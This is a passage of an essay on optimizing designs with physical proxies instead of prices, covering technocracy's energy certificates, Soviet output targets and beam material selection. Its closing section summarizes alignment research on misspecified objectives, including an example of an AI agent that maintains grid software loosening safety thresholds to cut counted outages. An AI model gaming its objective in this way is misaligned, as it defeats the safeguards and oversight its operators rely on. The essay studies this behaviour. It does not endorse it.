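Suppose the insulation contains 3,000 megajoules per cubic metre and costs $300 to buy and install. Heat costs 2 cents per megajoule, and *K* is 272, which is plausible for 30 years in a cool climate. These figures are illustrative, and the calculation ignores interest.

| | Lowest energy | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness | 30 cm | 13 cm |
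| Total energy | 1,810 MJ | 2,420 MJ |
| Total cost | $108 | $81 |

The lowest-energy wall costs 34% more than the cheapest one. The two designs would be the same only if heat cost 10 cents per megajoule, the insulation's price per megajoule of embodied energy. Minimizing energy treats a joule embodied in the foam and a joule from the boiler as equally expensive, but the builder pays five times as much for the joule in the foam because the foam's price also covers labour, equipment and transport. A higher heat price would narrow the gap, as a higher fuel price did for Johnson's minimum-fuel airliner.

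Minimizing carbon instead of energy gives yet another thickness. Suppose making the insulation releases 90 kg of carbon dioxide per cubic metre, and a gas boiler releases 0.06 kg per megajoule of heat. The lowest-carbon thickness is then 43 cm. If a heat pump running on clean electricity replaces the boiler and releases only 0.005 kg per megajoule, that thickness falls to 12 cm, because saving heat now avoids much less carbon. If the heat cost the same as before, the cheapest thickness would still be 13 cm, so the lowest-carbon wall would only coincidentally be close to the cheapest.

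## Could a whole economy run on physical units instead of money?

The technocracy movement of the 1930s wanted to replace money in North America with certificates denominated in energy, and it planned in detail how people would receive and spend them. But a charge based on energy can't help a producer choose between methods that use the same energy but different amounts of skilled labour, land or time. Nobody ever ran the scheme. The closest large-scale test of physical units was probably in the Soviet Union, which gave its factories targets in tonnes and metres, often with poor results.

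### Why Scott blamed prices for the Depression

Howard Scott (1890–1970) led the movement for most of his life. According to Technocracy Inc.'s *The Words and Wisdom of Howard Scott*, he was chief engineer of the Technical Alliance, a group of engineers and scientists who set out after the First World War to survey North America's energy use. The idea became a craze in the winter of 1932–33. Time's *Science* pages reported that a Manhattan dance hall named a dance after it and that a Chicago policeman arrested two men as "Reds" when he heard them arguing about it. Columbia University, which had worked with Scott on the energy survey, soon broke with him, and in March 1933 he founded Technocracy Inc.

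Technocracy Inc. published the movement's textbook, *Technocracy Study Course*, in 1934. Much of it is credited to M. King Hubbert, a geophysicist who later became famous for predicting when US oil production would peak.

In a radio broadcast in January 1933, Scott defined a price system as any control of exchange or energy flow based on the valuation of commodities. By that definition, Soviet Russia had one too. He argued that such systems date from a time when people did nearly all the work. Between 1830 and 1929, the US population grew tenfold, while the country's energy use grew about 350-fold. The first blast furnace in Massachusetts made about 3 tons of iron a week, while a modern one made over 1,000 tons a day with fewer than half as many men. Scott said that because most people earn money by selling their working hours, total purchasing power would fall as machines replaced those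 hours, and the system would go out of balance. Debt was also growing faster than production and had passed $200 billion.

He warned that if the trends continued, 20 million Americans would be out of work within 18 months. Unemployment peaked in 1933, at about 13 million on the usual estimates, and fell for the next four years while machines kept improving. He overlooked that when a machine reduces a company's wage bill, the savings go to customers as lower prices or to owners as profit. Either group can spend the money, although in a depression they may not.

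### Buying a pair of shoes

Under the technocrats' plan, a board called the Continental Control would decide how much energy the continent could use over two years. It would first set aside energy for new factories, roads, schools, hospitals and local transport, then divide the rest equally among all adults over 25. The *Technocracy Study Course* gives the example of 100,000 kilocalories per person per day (about 116 kilowatt-hours), or 73 million kilocalories over the two years.

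People would draw on the allowance with certificates that worked rather like personal cheques. The certificates would have no face value until they were spent, and only the person named on them could use them. *The Energy Certificate* (Fezer, 1938), a pamphlet for the movement, follows a man buying shoes. He has 13,090 units left. He signs and hands over a certificate for 23 units, and the next one in his book shows a balance of 13,067. A machine records the style, size and width of the shoes, the time of the sale, and the buyer's sex, age group and job.

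The shop would cancel the certificate and send the record to a central office. Planners there would see that one pair of size 11 shoes had left the shelf, and would tell the leather industry to make more if stocks ran low. Any allowance left at the end of the two years would expire, but people wouldn't need to save because they would keep getting new allowances for life. If they used only three-quarters of the energy budget, production would fall to match and the remaining coal would stay in the ground.

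This could work for recording sales and replacing stock. But suppose leather becomes scarce. A shop that charges money can raise the price of leather shoes, so that people who care less about new shoes wait or buy canvas ones. Under the certificate system, a pair would still take 23 units to buy, because the energy needed to make a product changes only when the process changes. The first customers to arrive would get the shoes. The planners would see the shortage, but the records wouldn't show how much anyone would have given up for a pair.

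### Choosing a tyre

For production, the rule was to use as little energy as possible for each unit of service. The *Study Course* compares three tyres:

| Life of tyre | Energy to make it | Energy per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 miles | 100 | 5 |
| 30,000 miles | 120 | 4 |
| 100,000 miles | 600 | 6 |

The second tyre is best by this rule. Dividing by miles is sensible because a factory that minimized only the energy in each tyre would choose the first, which wears out soonest.

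Mechanics also have to fit the tyres. The *Study Course* imagines a car lasting 300,000 miles, over which each wheel would need ten of the 30,000-mile tyres or three of the 100,000-mile ones. The longer-lasting tyres would take 600 more units of energy and save seven fittings. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the mechanics could be doing, but the rule selects the 30,000-mile tyre even if every garage has a long queue.

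Other examples in the book are less careful. The technocrats suggest replacing razor blades that last three days with ones that last three years, which would make about 99% of razor factories unnecessary. They simply assume that a good blade is as easy to make as a poor one. (They also make an arithmetic error. Ten million of the new blades would provide nearly 11 billion shaves, ten times the figure they give.)

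### Two workshops with the same energy bill

Suppose two workshops make identical shoes and use the same energy. The first employs skilled cutters who waste little leather, while the second cuts by machine and needs more hides. These figures are invented:

| | First workshop | Second workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Energy charge | 23 units | 23 units |
| Skilled labour | 3 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Pasture, for one year | 40 m² | 120 m² |

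The second workshop saves 2.5 hours of skilled work but uses 80 m² more pasture. It is the better choice only if an hour of a shoemaker's time is worth more than a year's use of 32 m² of land. Rents and wages would show which is better, but the certificate charge is 23 units for both workshops, and would be the same if one took six weeks longer to deliver.

Converting labour into energy doesn't solve the problem. The movement's energy survey counted eight hours of one man's time as 1.5 million foot-pounds, according to Time's *Science* report on Scott. That is about 2 megajoules, so the extra 2.5 hours in the first workshop would add about as much energy as 20 millilitres of petrol contains. An hour of a shoemaker's time would count the same as an hour of sweeping. Fezer left out human energy on the grounds that it made up less than 2% of the total.

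An accountant could instead count all the energy that workers consume at home, as Costanza and Herendeen did. With an allowance of 100,000 kilocalories a day and the 660-hour working year that the technocrats hoped for, each hour of work would embody about 55,000 kilocalories, compared with about 61 by the survey's method. The choice of method would therefore change the weight of labour in the charge about 900-fold, and there is no physical reason to prefer either. Since every adult would have the same allowance, an hour of the shoemaker's work would still count the same as an hour of the sweeper's.

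### What the technocrats offered instead

One of several other rules in the *Study Course* for such choices is to consider total supply. The technocrats rejected houses made of chromium and similar metals because the continent needed about 50 million dwellings and industry needed those metals for alloys. But this rule doesn't settle how to divide chromium between cutlery and machine tools when there isn't enough for both.

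For cars, they added a charge for time. People would borrow cars from public garages and pay by the mile, but anyone who left a car standing would pay for the miles an average car would have covered in that time. If that average was 10 miles an hour, someone who kept a car for a day and drove 30 miles would pay for 240. This is a reasonable way to stop people from hoarding cars, but the borrower pays eight times the charge for the distance driven because other people want the car. The charge is a rental price expressed in energy, with each hour converted into 10 miles. Since that rate comes from a national average, the charge would be the same whether few people wanted a car that day or many did.

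The technocrats planned to get rid of busy days as well. They would divide workers into seven groups, each working four days and then taking three off on a staggered schedule, so that roads, factories and beaches would be equally busy every day. In the final version, people would work four-hour shifts around the clock, rotating so that everyone took a turn at night. If a husband and wife had different days off, one could transfer to the other's group, which the *Study Course* calls "a mere administrative detail". Peak prices let people decide whether avoiding the crowd is worth the trouble, but under this calendar few people would have had that choice.

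They proposed ploughing farmland two or three feet deep and fertilizing it heavily, so that an area little larger than Illinois could feed the United States. This saves land but may well use more energy per bushel, and they give no energy figures. Their own rule might have favoured shallower ploughing of a larger area.

The technocrats left everything else to a research staff. The lesson on organization, reproduced in the *2010 On Line Technocracy Study Course project* (2010), gives that staff sole authority to decide when and where a new method would come into use. The model was the Bell telephone system, where engineers chose between circuits by testing them. Such tests can show which circuit gives a clearer line, but not whether the copper would be more useful in motors. Bell's engineers could also look up the price of copper, which the technocrats' research staff could not have done.

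### Critics and replies

Many early critics attacked technocracy's politics. Al Smith, the former governor of New York, said the country had just had a government of engineers and hadn't liked it, referring to President Hoover. The British socialist Hardcastle quoted the joke but thought technocracy had come to mean more than that. Writing in the American labour press, Ebert (1933), in *Techno-Crazy That's Capitalism*, disputed the view that capitalists caused crises because they didn't understand modern technology. He attributed this view to Scott and the economist Thorstein Veblen. Temple (1944) denied that technocracy was an American form of socialism or that it had contributed anything new and valuable. A reviewer in VQR was more sympathetic and accepted the claim that machines had made some basic economic and political institutions obsolete.

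Scott replied in his broadcast that most of his critics were trying to preserve "value", which he considered irrelevant to an industrial society. In 1921 he had said that he expected engineers to succeed where politicians failed because engineers don't disagree about facts and find out what they don't know. Engineers may be able to agree on how much energy it takes to make a shoe, but two engineers who agreed on every figure for the two workshops could still disagree about which should get the order.

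The movement's main answer to economists was abundance. Fezer pointed out that nobody trades air, because there is plenty of it, and argued that the same could become true of anything else people needed. He acknowledged that the certificates wouldn't suit a society "operating under scarcity conditions". This is a large concession, because the things used to make shoes can be scarce even when shoes are plentiful. Even if every shop were full, a skilled worker could do only one job at a time, and the technocrats wanted people to work only four hours a day.

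Later supporters dealt with scarcity in other ways. The *Technocracy Study Course Supplement to lesson 21* (2010) proposes giving each citizen a "consumer profile" that would match them to the goods they were entitled to. A hunter's profile would qualify him for a gun and ammunition, and a clothing designer's would give her access to fabric and special machines. The supplement acknowledges that the market largely does this job today by limiting what people can afford, that energy charges would be approximate, and that no such society has ever existed.

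### Soviet glass and chandeliers

Soviet planners set factories production targets in physical units, often tonnes, metres or pieces, and a manager's bonus depended on reaching them. In his 1958 *Economica* paper "The Problem of 'Success Indicators' in Soviet Industry", the British economist Alec Nove examined why these targets went wrong. The planners couldn't specify every size and grade of every product, so they set totals and left much of the mix to the manager. If the total was in tonnes, making heavy products was the easiest way to reach it.

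Suppose a glassworks has to produce 750 tonnes of window glass. A square metre weighs 2.5 kg for each millimetre of thickness, so the glassworks can meet its target with 100,000 m² of glass 3 mm thick or 50,000 m² of glass 6 mm thick. Making the thicker glass leaves fewer sheets to cut and pack, but it fills half as many windows. If the planners set the target in square metres instead, the manager has a reason to make the glass as thin as the inspectors will allow.

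In his later book *The Soviet Economic System* (1977), Nove wrote that Soviet sheet steel was notoriously heavy for this reason, and that glass was too heavy and paper too thick when their plans were in tonnes. In a speech that *Pravda* printed in July 1959, Khrushchev complained that factories were making chandeliers as heavy as possible because the plan counted output in tonnes. The story of a factory that met its target with one gigantic nail is less reliable evidence, since it comes from a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*. Joseph Berliner, an American economist who interviewed former Soviet managers for *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), found that they often produced the wrong mix of goods to reach their totals.

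A target in tonnes rewards added weight, whereas aircraft designers removed weight even when that raised the cost. Both approaches ignore what a particular kilogram does for the user and what it costs to add or remove. For the metal arm in the first section, an optimizer that minimizes mass chooses aluminium whatever the machine time costs. A factory with a target in tonnes would choose steel, also regardless of cost, and would make the arm thicker than necessary if it could. Either would keep changing the weight until a design rule or an inspector stopped it.

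Soviet experience isn't a direct test of energy certificates, because the Soviet Union paid wages in roubles and many of its problems had other causes. Under the technocrats' plan, customers could also have left an ugly chandelier in the shop, and production would then have fallen. That would have been an improvement for household goods, but steel sheet goes mostly to other factories, which wouldn't have bought it with certificates. Factories that had to minimize energy per unit of service would also have had a reason to choose an easy definition of service. Service is fairly simple to measure for a tyre, by counting the miles it lasts, but much harder for a chandelier.

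Money targets also failed when the amounts had little to do with what buyers wanted. Nove noted that a target for gross output in roubles rewarded managers for using expensive materials, since their cost counted towards the total. In 1965 the Soviet government began to judge factories more by sales and profit, but it still set most prices itself. The socialist calculation debate, which began in the 1920s, was about whether planners could find useful prices without markets.

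### Energy and computing power as currency

Technology executives have recently revived the idea of a currency based on physical units. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Nikhil Kamath, Elon Musk called energy the true currency and predicted that money would stop mattering once AI and robots could meet everyone's needs. He gave far less detail than the *Study Course* and didn't explain who would issue the currency or how anyone would set a charge for a haircut. His example was Bitcoin, which takes a lot of electricity to produce, but that electricity doesn't fix its value. When the price of a bitcoin rises, it becomes profitable to use more electricity competing for the same number of new coins, so the energy cost tends to follow the price.

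Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went slightly further on Theo Von's podcast in July 2025. He suggested giving everyone in the world an equal share of the output of AI systems, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. He presented this as a crazy idea rather than a plan. The proposal resembles the technocrats' equal allowance, except that people could sell their tokens, which Scott's certificates were designed to prevent. Because buyers would pay for the tokens in ordinary money, it would distribute a valuable asset without replacing prices. Tokens would also be an unstable unit, since a token from a better model can be worth much more than one from an older model, even if both take the same energy to produce.

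## How much design quality is lost without prices, and can it be recovered?

Leaving prices out of the design process can add nothing to a design's cost or multiply it, depending mostly on what the product is for. In the example below, minimizing mass nearly triples the total cost of a beam in a car but selects the cheapest beam for an aircraft. Engineers can recover most of the loss by having the optimizer return many good designs and applying prices afterwards. However, this is reliable only if the optimizer tracks everything that costs money, in which case it can rule out very few designs.

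### One beam in three materials

Suppose a beam with a square cross-section has to have a certain length and stiffness. A steel one weighs 10 kg. As with the metal arm in the first section, a less stiff material can still make a lighter beam if it is less dense. The stiffness of a square beam is proportional to *E* times the fourth power of its width, so the area it needs is proportional to 1/√*E*, and its mass is proportional to

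$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{E}}$$

where *ρ* is the density. Ashby (2000), in *Multi-Objective Optimization in Material Design and Selection*, calls a group of properties like this a material index, and gives different ones for cables, panels and springs. With typical properties, the beam weighs 5.96 kg in aluminium and 2.73 kg in carbon-fibre composite.

| | Mass | Price per kg | Material cost | Embodied energy |
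|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 10.00 kg | $1.00 | $10.00 | 250 MJ |
| Aluminium | 5.96 kg | $2.70 | $16.09 | 1,192 MJ |
| Carbon fibre | 2.73 kg | $40.00 | $109.20 | 819 MJ |

The prices are illustrative and leave out labour. The energy column uses the earlier figures for steel and new aluminium, and an assumed 300 megajoules per kilogram for carbon fibre, for which estimates vary widely.

An optimizer that minimizes mass will always choose carbon fibre, and one that minimizes embodied energy will choose steel unless the aluminium comes from scrap. To find out what either choice loses, we need to know what a lighter beam is worth. Ashby adds the objectives together in a value function:

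$$V = C + \alpha m$$

The best beam has the lowest *V* = *C* + *αm*, where *C* is the beam's cost, *m* is its mass, and *α* is the exchange constant, the most money worth spending to save a kilogram. Steel and aluminium tie when 10 + 10*α* = 16.09 + 5.96*α*, which gives an *α* of $1.51 per kilogram, and aluminium and carbon fibre tie at $28.8. Steel is therefore best below $1.51, aluminium between the two values, and carbon fibre above $28.8.

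| | *V* at $5 per kg | Loss | *V* at $100 per kg | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel (lowest energy) | $60.00 | $14.11 | $1,010.00 | $627.80 |
| Aluminium | $45.89 | none | $612.09 | $229.89 |
| Carbon fibre (lowest mass) | $122.85 | $76.96 | $382.20 | none |

At $5 a kilogram, minimizing either mass or energy leads to the wrong beam, and minimizing mass gives the worse result. At $100 a kilogram, minimizing mass leads to the right beam, while minimizing energy loses about $628.

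### What is a kilogram worth?

Ashby estimated exchange constants for several kinds of vehicle. His figures are in pounds sterling from around 2000, when a pound was worth about $1.60. The last column shows which of the three beams would be cheapest overall.

| Vehicle | Value of saving 1 kg | Basis | Cheapest beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family car | £0.5–1.5 | Fuel saved | Steel or aluminium |
| Truck | £5–10 | Extra payload | Aluminium |
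| Civil aircraft | £100–500 | Extra payload | Carbon fibre |
| Military vehicle | £500–1,000 | Payload and performance | Carbon fibre |
| Spacecraft | £3,000–10,000 | Extra payload | Carbon fibre |
| Bicycle | £80–1,000 | What buyers pay | Carbon fibre |

Real vehicles follow roughly the same order. *Objectives in conflict*, a set of lecture slides on choosing materials, shows the dominant structural material changing from steel to aluminium to advanced composites across five transport systems. Ansys includes the method in its materials software as a "penalty function", which its *Material selection* defines. The truck example in Ansys' *Plotting a penalty function as a line* uses $5 per kilogram and finds magnesium and aluminium alloys best, and polymers and composites worst.

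For a car, the constant comes mostly from fuel. Suppose every 100 kg makes a car burn another 0.2 litres per 100 km. Over 200,000 km, each kilogram then uses 4 litres, which cost $5 at $1.25 a litre. If fuel doubled in price, the constant would be $10, but aluminium would still be the best choice. A designer therefore only needs a price accurate enough to show that a kilogram is worth between $1.51 and $28.8.

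Bicycles have no fuel bill, so Ashby plotted their prices against their masses and used the slope as the exchange constant. It is small for cheap, heavy bicycles and very large for light, expensive ones. He says part of this value is "perceived", meaning that fashion and advertising affect it as well as performance. The constant can also jump for legal reasons. A carmaker whose fleet breaks a fuel-consumption rule will pay more than usual to save weight, as will an engine maker that has missed the power-to-weight ratio it promised a customer.

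Getting the number can take a lot of work. Ansys' *Evaluating exchange constants* recommends the fuel calculation for vehicles but says that the value often comes from experience and otherwise takes significant research. Aerospace engineers have long written about the "value of a pound". It is a listed subject in *Technical Papers*, the catalogue of SAWE, a society of weight engineers. In a 1994 paper listed there, Burns derives the value from how an aircraft's unit cost and lifetime fuel cost change with weight. Wätzold's 2021 paper estimates best, worst and most likely cases for a new component, then condenses them into one value for everyday decisions.

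Sometimes a small error in the constant changes the answer. Ashby also worked out the best material for a flat panel of fixed stiffness. With the constant at £0.5 per kilogram, nodular cast iron beats an aluminium alloy by 2%. By his figures the two would tie at about £0.54, so the aluminium would win over most of his range for a family car. Choosing the wrong one matters little near that point, because the totals are almost equal. A large error can matter much more. At £500 per kilogram, the best panel is beryllium, and cast iron scores more than three times as badly, but at £0.5 beryllium scores 68 times as badly as cast iron.

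### A ceiling on the loss

We can work out how much a proxy could lose us without trying every design. Let *q* be a list of the quantities a design uses, such as kilograms of each metal and minutes of welding, and let *p* be their prices. The design's cost is *p·q*, the sum of each price times its quantity. The optimizer doesn't have the prices, so it minimizes *w·q*, where *w* is a list of proxy weights. We call its choice *q*_proxy and the cheapest design *q*_best.

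The optimizer chose *q*_proxy because no design scored lower, so

$$w \cdot (q_{\text{proxy}} - q_{\text{best}}) \le 0$$

Multiply this by any positive number *k* and subtract it from the loss. Since we are subtracting something that is zero or negative, the result can't be smaller than the loss:

$$p \cdot (q_{\text{proxy}} - q_{\text{best}}) \le (p - k w) \cdot (q_{\text{proxy}} - q_{\text{best}})$$

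If the weights *w* are proportional to the prices *p*, then *p* − *kw* is zero for some *k*, and no design quality is lost. The optimizer therefore needs only relative prices. If every price doubled, it would choose the same design.

Anyone who knows both designs exactly can calculate the loss directly and doesn't need the bound. It is more useful when we know only the design that the optimizer returned. Set *k* to the lowest price per unit of proxy. Then no entry in *p* − *kw* is negative, and since a design can't use a negative amount of anything, we can drop *q*_best:

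$$\text{loss} \le (p - k w) \cdot q_{\text{proxy}}$$

For the beam, let *q* be the masses in kilograms of steel, aluminium and carbon fibre. At $5 per kilogram saved, their full prices, including the cost of carrying the beam, are $6, $7.70 and $45 per kilogram. A mass objective gives every kilogram a weight of 1, so *k* is 6, and *p* − *kw* is 0, 1.70 and 39. The lightest beam contains 2.73 kg of carbon fibre, so it is at most 39 × 2.73 = $106 worse than the best beam. The actual loss is $77.

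Raising the exchange constant adds the same amount to all three prices and to *k*, so the ceiling stays at $106. The energy objective's loss has no such ceiling. Once the exchange constant exceeds $28.8 per kilogram, each additional dollar per kilogram adds $7.27 to the loss, because the steel beam is 7.27 kg heavier than the carbon-fibre one.

There is also a limit on the ratio of the two costs. The proxy's choice can cost at most *R* times as much as the best design, where *R* is the highest price per unit of proxy divided by the lowest. (The proxy's choice costs at most the highest price per unit times its score. The best design scores at least as much and costs at least the lowest price per unit times its own score.) For the mass objective:

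| Value of saving 1 kg | Full price per kg, lowest to highest | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $6 to $45 | 7.5 |
| $100 | $101 to $140 | 1.39 |
| $5,000 | $5,001 to $5,040 | 1.008 |

When carrying a kilogram costs $5,000, minimizing mass can add at most 0.8% to the cost of this beam. This is the best case for NASA's mass conversions and for take-off weight. That small loss depends on the price per kilogram not changing with the design, but Jones's pump shows that the price can rise steeply when engineers save weight.

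The bound also explains why the penalty was 1% or less when engineers chose an airliner's engines by weight but about 100% for a steel building frame. Minimizing the weight of steel counts a $900 welded connection as zero. Its price per unit of proxy is therefore infinite, which makes *R* infinite too, so the bound sets no limit on how much a designer can overspend on connections to save steel.

### Applying the prices afterwards

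The main remedy is for the optimizer to return a Pareto front, the set of designs that no other design dominates. Ashby calls a design dominated if another is better on every listed quantity, though the usual definition requires only that the other design be better on one quantity and no worse on the rest. He describes three ways to choose from the front: by judgement, by setting limits on all but one quantity and minimizing that one, or with a value function. He says setting limits defeats the purpose of optimizing several quantities at once.

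All three materials are on the beam's front for mass and material cost. A designer who later learns that saving a kilogram is worth $5 can choose aluminium from it without running the search again. The front can also contain designs that no exchange constant would select. If aluminium weren't available, a new alloy that made a 5.96 kg beam for $70 would be on the front, but at any exchange constant either steel or carbon fibre would have a lower total. The alloy would still be the right choice for someone who wants the lightest beam within a firm budget of $80.

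Material cost already includes prices, so an optimizer without price data needs a Pareto front of physical quantities. The cheapest design is certain to be on that front if cost depends only on those quantities and rises whenever one of them rises and the others stay the same. A design off the front can't be the cheapest, because some other design uses less of at least one quantity and no more of the rest, and therefore costs less.

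The conditions can hold even if the optimizer has no price data and unit prices vary. A quantity discount that lowers the price per kilogram is fine, but one that makes 100 kg cost less in total than 90 kg would break the second condition.

The first condition fails much more often. Suppose the optimizer compares beams by mass and embodied energy. The carbon-fibre beam is lighter than the aluminium one and embodies less energy, so the optimizer discards the aluminium beam as dominated. When the designer then applies prices, valuing each kilogram saved at $5, only steel and carbon fibre are left. She chooses steel and loses $14 compared with aluminium, even though all her prices are right. If carbon fibre embodied more than 437 megajoules per kilogram, as some estimates suggest, aluminium would stay on the Pareto front. Whether the optimizer keeps the best beam therefore depends on an energy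 estimate that has little to do with the beam's cost.

### A box wing without prices

In *Life–Cycle Cost Multidisciplinary Optimization for Prandtl–Plane* (2004), Morino, Bernardini and colleagues designed the wings of an airliner about the size of the Airbus A380, with a lower front wing and an upper rear wing joined at the tips by vertical surfaces. Their cost model was linear. Over the aircraft's life, each extra kilogram of wing cost the airline $7,650, and each extra kilogram of fuel carried cost $4,100.

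Because cost depended on just these two masses, the team could separate the search from the economics. The optimizer minimized a weighted sum,

$$J = \eta\,\frac{W_{\text{wing}}}{100} + (1-\eta)\,\frac{W_{\text{fuel}}}{150}$$

with both weights in tonnes. They ran it for different values of *η* and worked out the right value separately. The search takes a lot of computing, while the cost estimate is quick but depends on things like the price of fuel, which can change from day to day. If the fuel price changes, only the quick part needs repeating.

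| | *η* = 0.5 | *η* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-span of the front wing | 33.37 m | 32.61 m |
| Wing weight | 143.96 t | 143.61 t |
| Fuel weight | 161.37 t | 161.63 t |

The two designs are nearly the same, and at the study's prices their costs differ by about $1.6 million per aircraft, less than 0.1% of the roughly $1.8 billion that the wing and fuel cost over 20 years. The costs per kilogram imply an *η* of about 0.55, between the values for the two designs. (The paper gives 0.445, but its figures imply that value for fuel.) A rough idea of relative prices was therefore enough here.

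The weak point is the list of costs per pound, because Morino and colleagues assumed that each part of the new aircraft would cost as much per pound as the same part of an A380. They estimated that a pound of the A380's vertical tail costs about 2.5 times as much to manufacture as a pound of its wing. If the surfaces that join the new aircraft's two wings cost as much per pound as a tail, the cost of the wing system would depend on its shape as well as its total weight. No value of *η* could correct for that, because the optimizer would have added the cheap and expensive pounds together.

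Other aircraft designers use a full Pareto front. *Simultaneous Aircraft Sizing and Multi-Objective Optimization* (2021) describes a search that minimizes an aircraft's maximum weight on the ground, its takeoff runway length, and the fuel it needs for the trip it was designed for. A second version minimizes fuel over all the trips that airlines actually fly with that kind of aircraft, and adds a fourth objective, to make the aircraft able to fly more of those trips. An aircraft that can cover more routes has to be larger and uses more fuel on each one, so a person has to choose between coverage and fuel use.

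### The price of a complete list

The optimizer can be sure of keeping the aluminium beam if it lists the kilograms of each material separately. The steel beam then uses 10 kg of steel and no aluminium or carbon fibre, while the other two use no steel. No beam dominates another, so all three stay on the front whatever their prices.

Comparing designs resource by resource, without prices, rules out very few of them. A 12 kg steel beam would be ruled out by a lighter steel beam of the same stiffness, because it uses more steel and saves nothing. But a brass or gold beam would remain, because neither uses any steel. If the list also includes welding, machining and oven time, any design that saves a minute of one process remains, however much it uses of the others.

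A simple calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose there are 1,000 designs and their quantities are unrelated, so that a good score on one says nothing about the others. Sort the designs from best to worst on the last quantity. The design in place *k* is on the front only if none of the *k* − 1 designs above it beats it on all the other quantities. If *N*(*n*, *m*) is the average size of the front for *n* designs and *m* quantities, this gives

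$$N(n, m) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{N(k, m-1)}{k}, \qquad N(n, 1) = 1$$

| Listed quantities | Designs on the front, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 10 | 765 |
| 20 | 999 |

With 20 quantities, the optimizer rules out about one design. Real quantities are related, which can make the Pareto front smaller or larger. A heavier beam of the same material usually needs more energy and machining too, which shrinks the front. Materials and processes that can replace each other, like steel and aluminium, enlarge it.

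The list has to be long enough to include whatever costs money and short enough to leave a choice that people can handle. Rough prices are a good way to reconcile these two requirements. Sirisalee, Parks and colleagues (2003), in *A New Approach to Multi-Criteria Material Selection in Engineering Design*, start from the problem that designers know the relative value of their objectives only imprecisely. A designer who has price ranges instead of exact prices can discard any design that is more expensive than some other one at every combination of prices in the ranges. Suppose steel costs $0.80–1.20 per kilogram, aluminium $2–3.50 and carbon fibre $25–50, and that saving a kilogram is worth $4–10. Aluminium then makes the best beam even at the prices least favourable to it. Even a vague idea of prices is enough to rule out brass and gold.

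### What happens to whatever the list omits

Value functions sometimes omit things people care about. Ashby's value function for the panel, which favoured beryllium at £500 per kilogram, includes only mass and material cost. Beryllium dust can cause a fatal lung disease, so someone has to consider that risk separately.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how optimization affects quantities left out of the objective. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually requires less of another. A robot maximizes a score that includes only some of the attributes.

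Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score will be at its lowest possible value. If one of them were any higher, the robot could reduce it and use the freed resources to improve its score, so the state wouldn't be final. For example, suppose a steel beam has an extra millimetre of thickness to allow for rust. If neither the objective nor the constraints account for rust, an optimizer that minimizes mass will remove the millimetre.

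The harm from omitting an attribute depends on how low that attribute can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions under which the person can end up arbitrarily badly off. One is that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. The other is, roughly, that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as is often true when returns diminish. They illustrate this with a program that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and the well-being of the community, but can include only two of these in the score. Whichever two they choose, the total benefit eventually falls below where it started.

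If a design code requires an extra millimetre of metal to allow for rust, minimizing mass can't reduce the allowance below that. Limits like this are probably a large part of why engineers can use crude objectives such as mass without disaster. The limits cover what has gone wrong before, so they protect less well against a design that is new in a way nobody anticipated, like Johnson's 88-degree wing.

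Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep every attribute omitted from its score at its current level. This guarantees that a better score is a real improvement, but it is hard to do when nobody has listed those attributes. The second is for people to update the score as the work goes on, each time including the attributes with the highest "sensitivity", which is the benefit from a bit more of an attribute divided by the resources it uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating improves the outcome as long as the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond. Combining both remedies leads to the best possible state. Sensitivity is close to what an engineer wants from an exchange constant, and people have to keep supplying it because it changes with the design.

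An optimizer that counts everything people value can still choose badly if it trades one thing against another at the wrong rate. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that such an optimizer will reach the Pareto front, but that some wrong rates will take it to the front's worst point. In one of their examples, an AI system runs a restaurant and optimizes for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. At some rates, it makes as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely. Similarly, an optimizer that counted both the price and the mass of our beam, but valued saving a kilogram at $100 when it was worth $5, would choose carbon fibre, the worst of the three materials.

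Cross and colleagues prove that bad rates exist, but say their result doesn't show how likely an optimizer is to have them. How much harm bad rates do also depends on the shape of the front. Changing *η* from 0.5 to 0.6 made little difference to the box-wing airliner.

The loss also depends on how hard the optimizer searches. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the gap between a measure and the true goal as random. If very large gaps are fairly common, the designs with the best scores tend to be those where the measure is most wrong. Optimizing the measure further can then do harm, whereas in milder cases it just doesn't help. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the effect depends on how the gap and the goal are related. In one of its cases, large gaps coincide with poor results on the goal, and the goal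 gets worse faster when extreme gaps are rarer, which is the opposite of what one might expect. Mass and cost may well be related in a similar way, because the lightest designs tend to rely on exotic materials and a lot of machining.

This suggests not searching too hard for designs that score well on a proxy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective will do worse than one that acts at random, unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. They also prove that even a little information can help if the search is weakened enough by penalizing the agent for moving away from a safe default. In their example, an AI system maintains the software of an electricity grid, and its score depends partly on having few outages. Most outages are protective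 shutdowns, so it improves its score by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger them.

Their first result assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, or at most something about a group of similar ones. That seems much too pessimistic for beams, because their cost varies smoothly with size. Still, engineers are familiar with the practical lesson that a new beam 10% lighter than a proven one is less likely to have an unexpected problem than one 70% lighter.

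### Cobalt after February 2025

Scarcity is difficult to include in a list of physical proxies because it isn't a property of the design. A kilogram of cobalt has the same mass, volume and embodied energy whether cobalt is plentiful or scarce.

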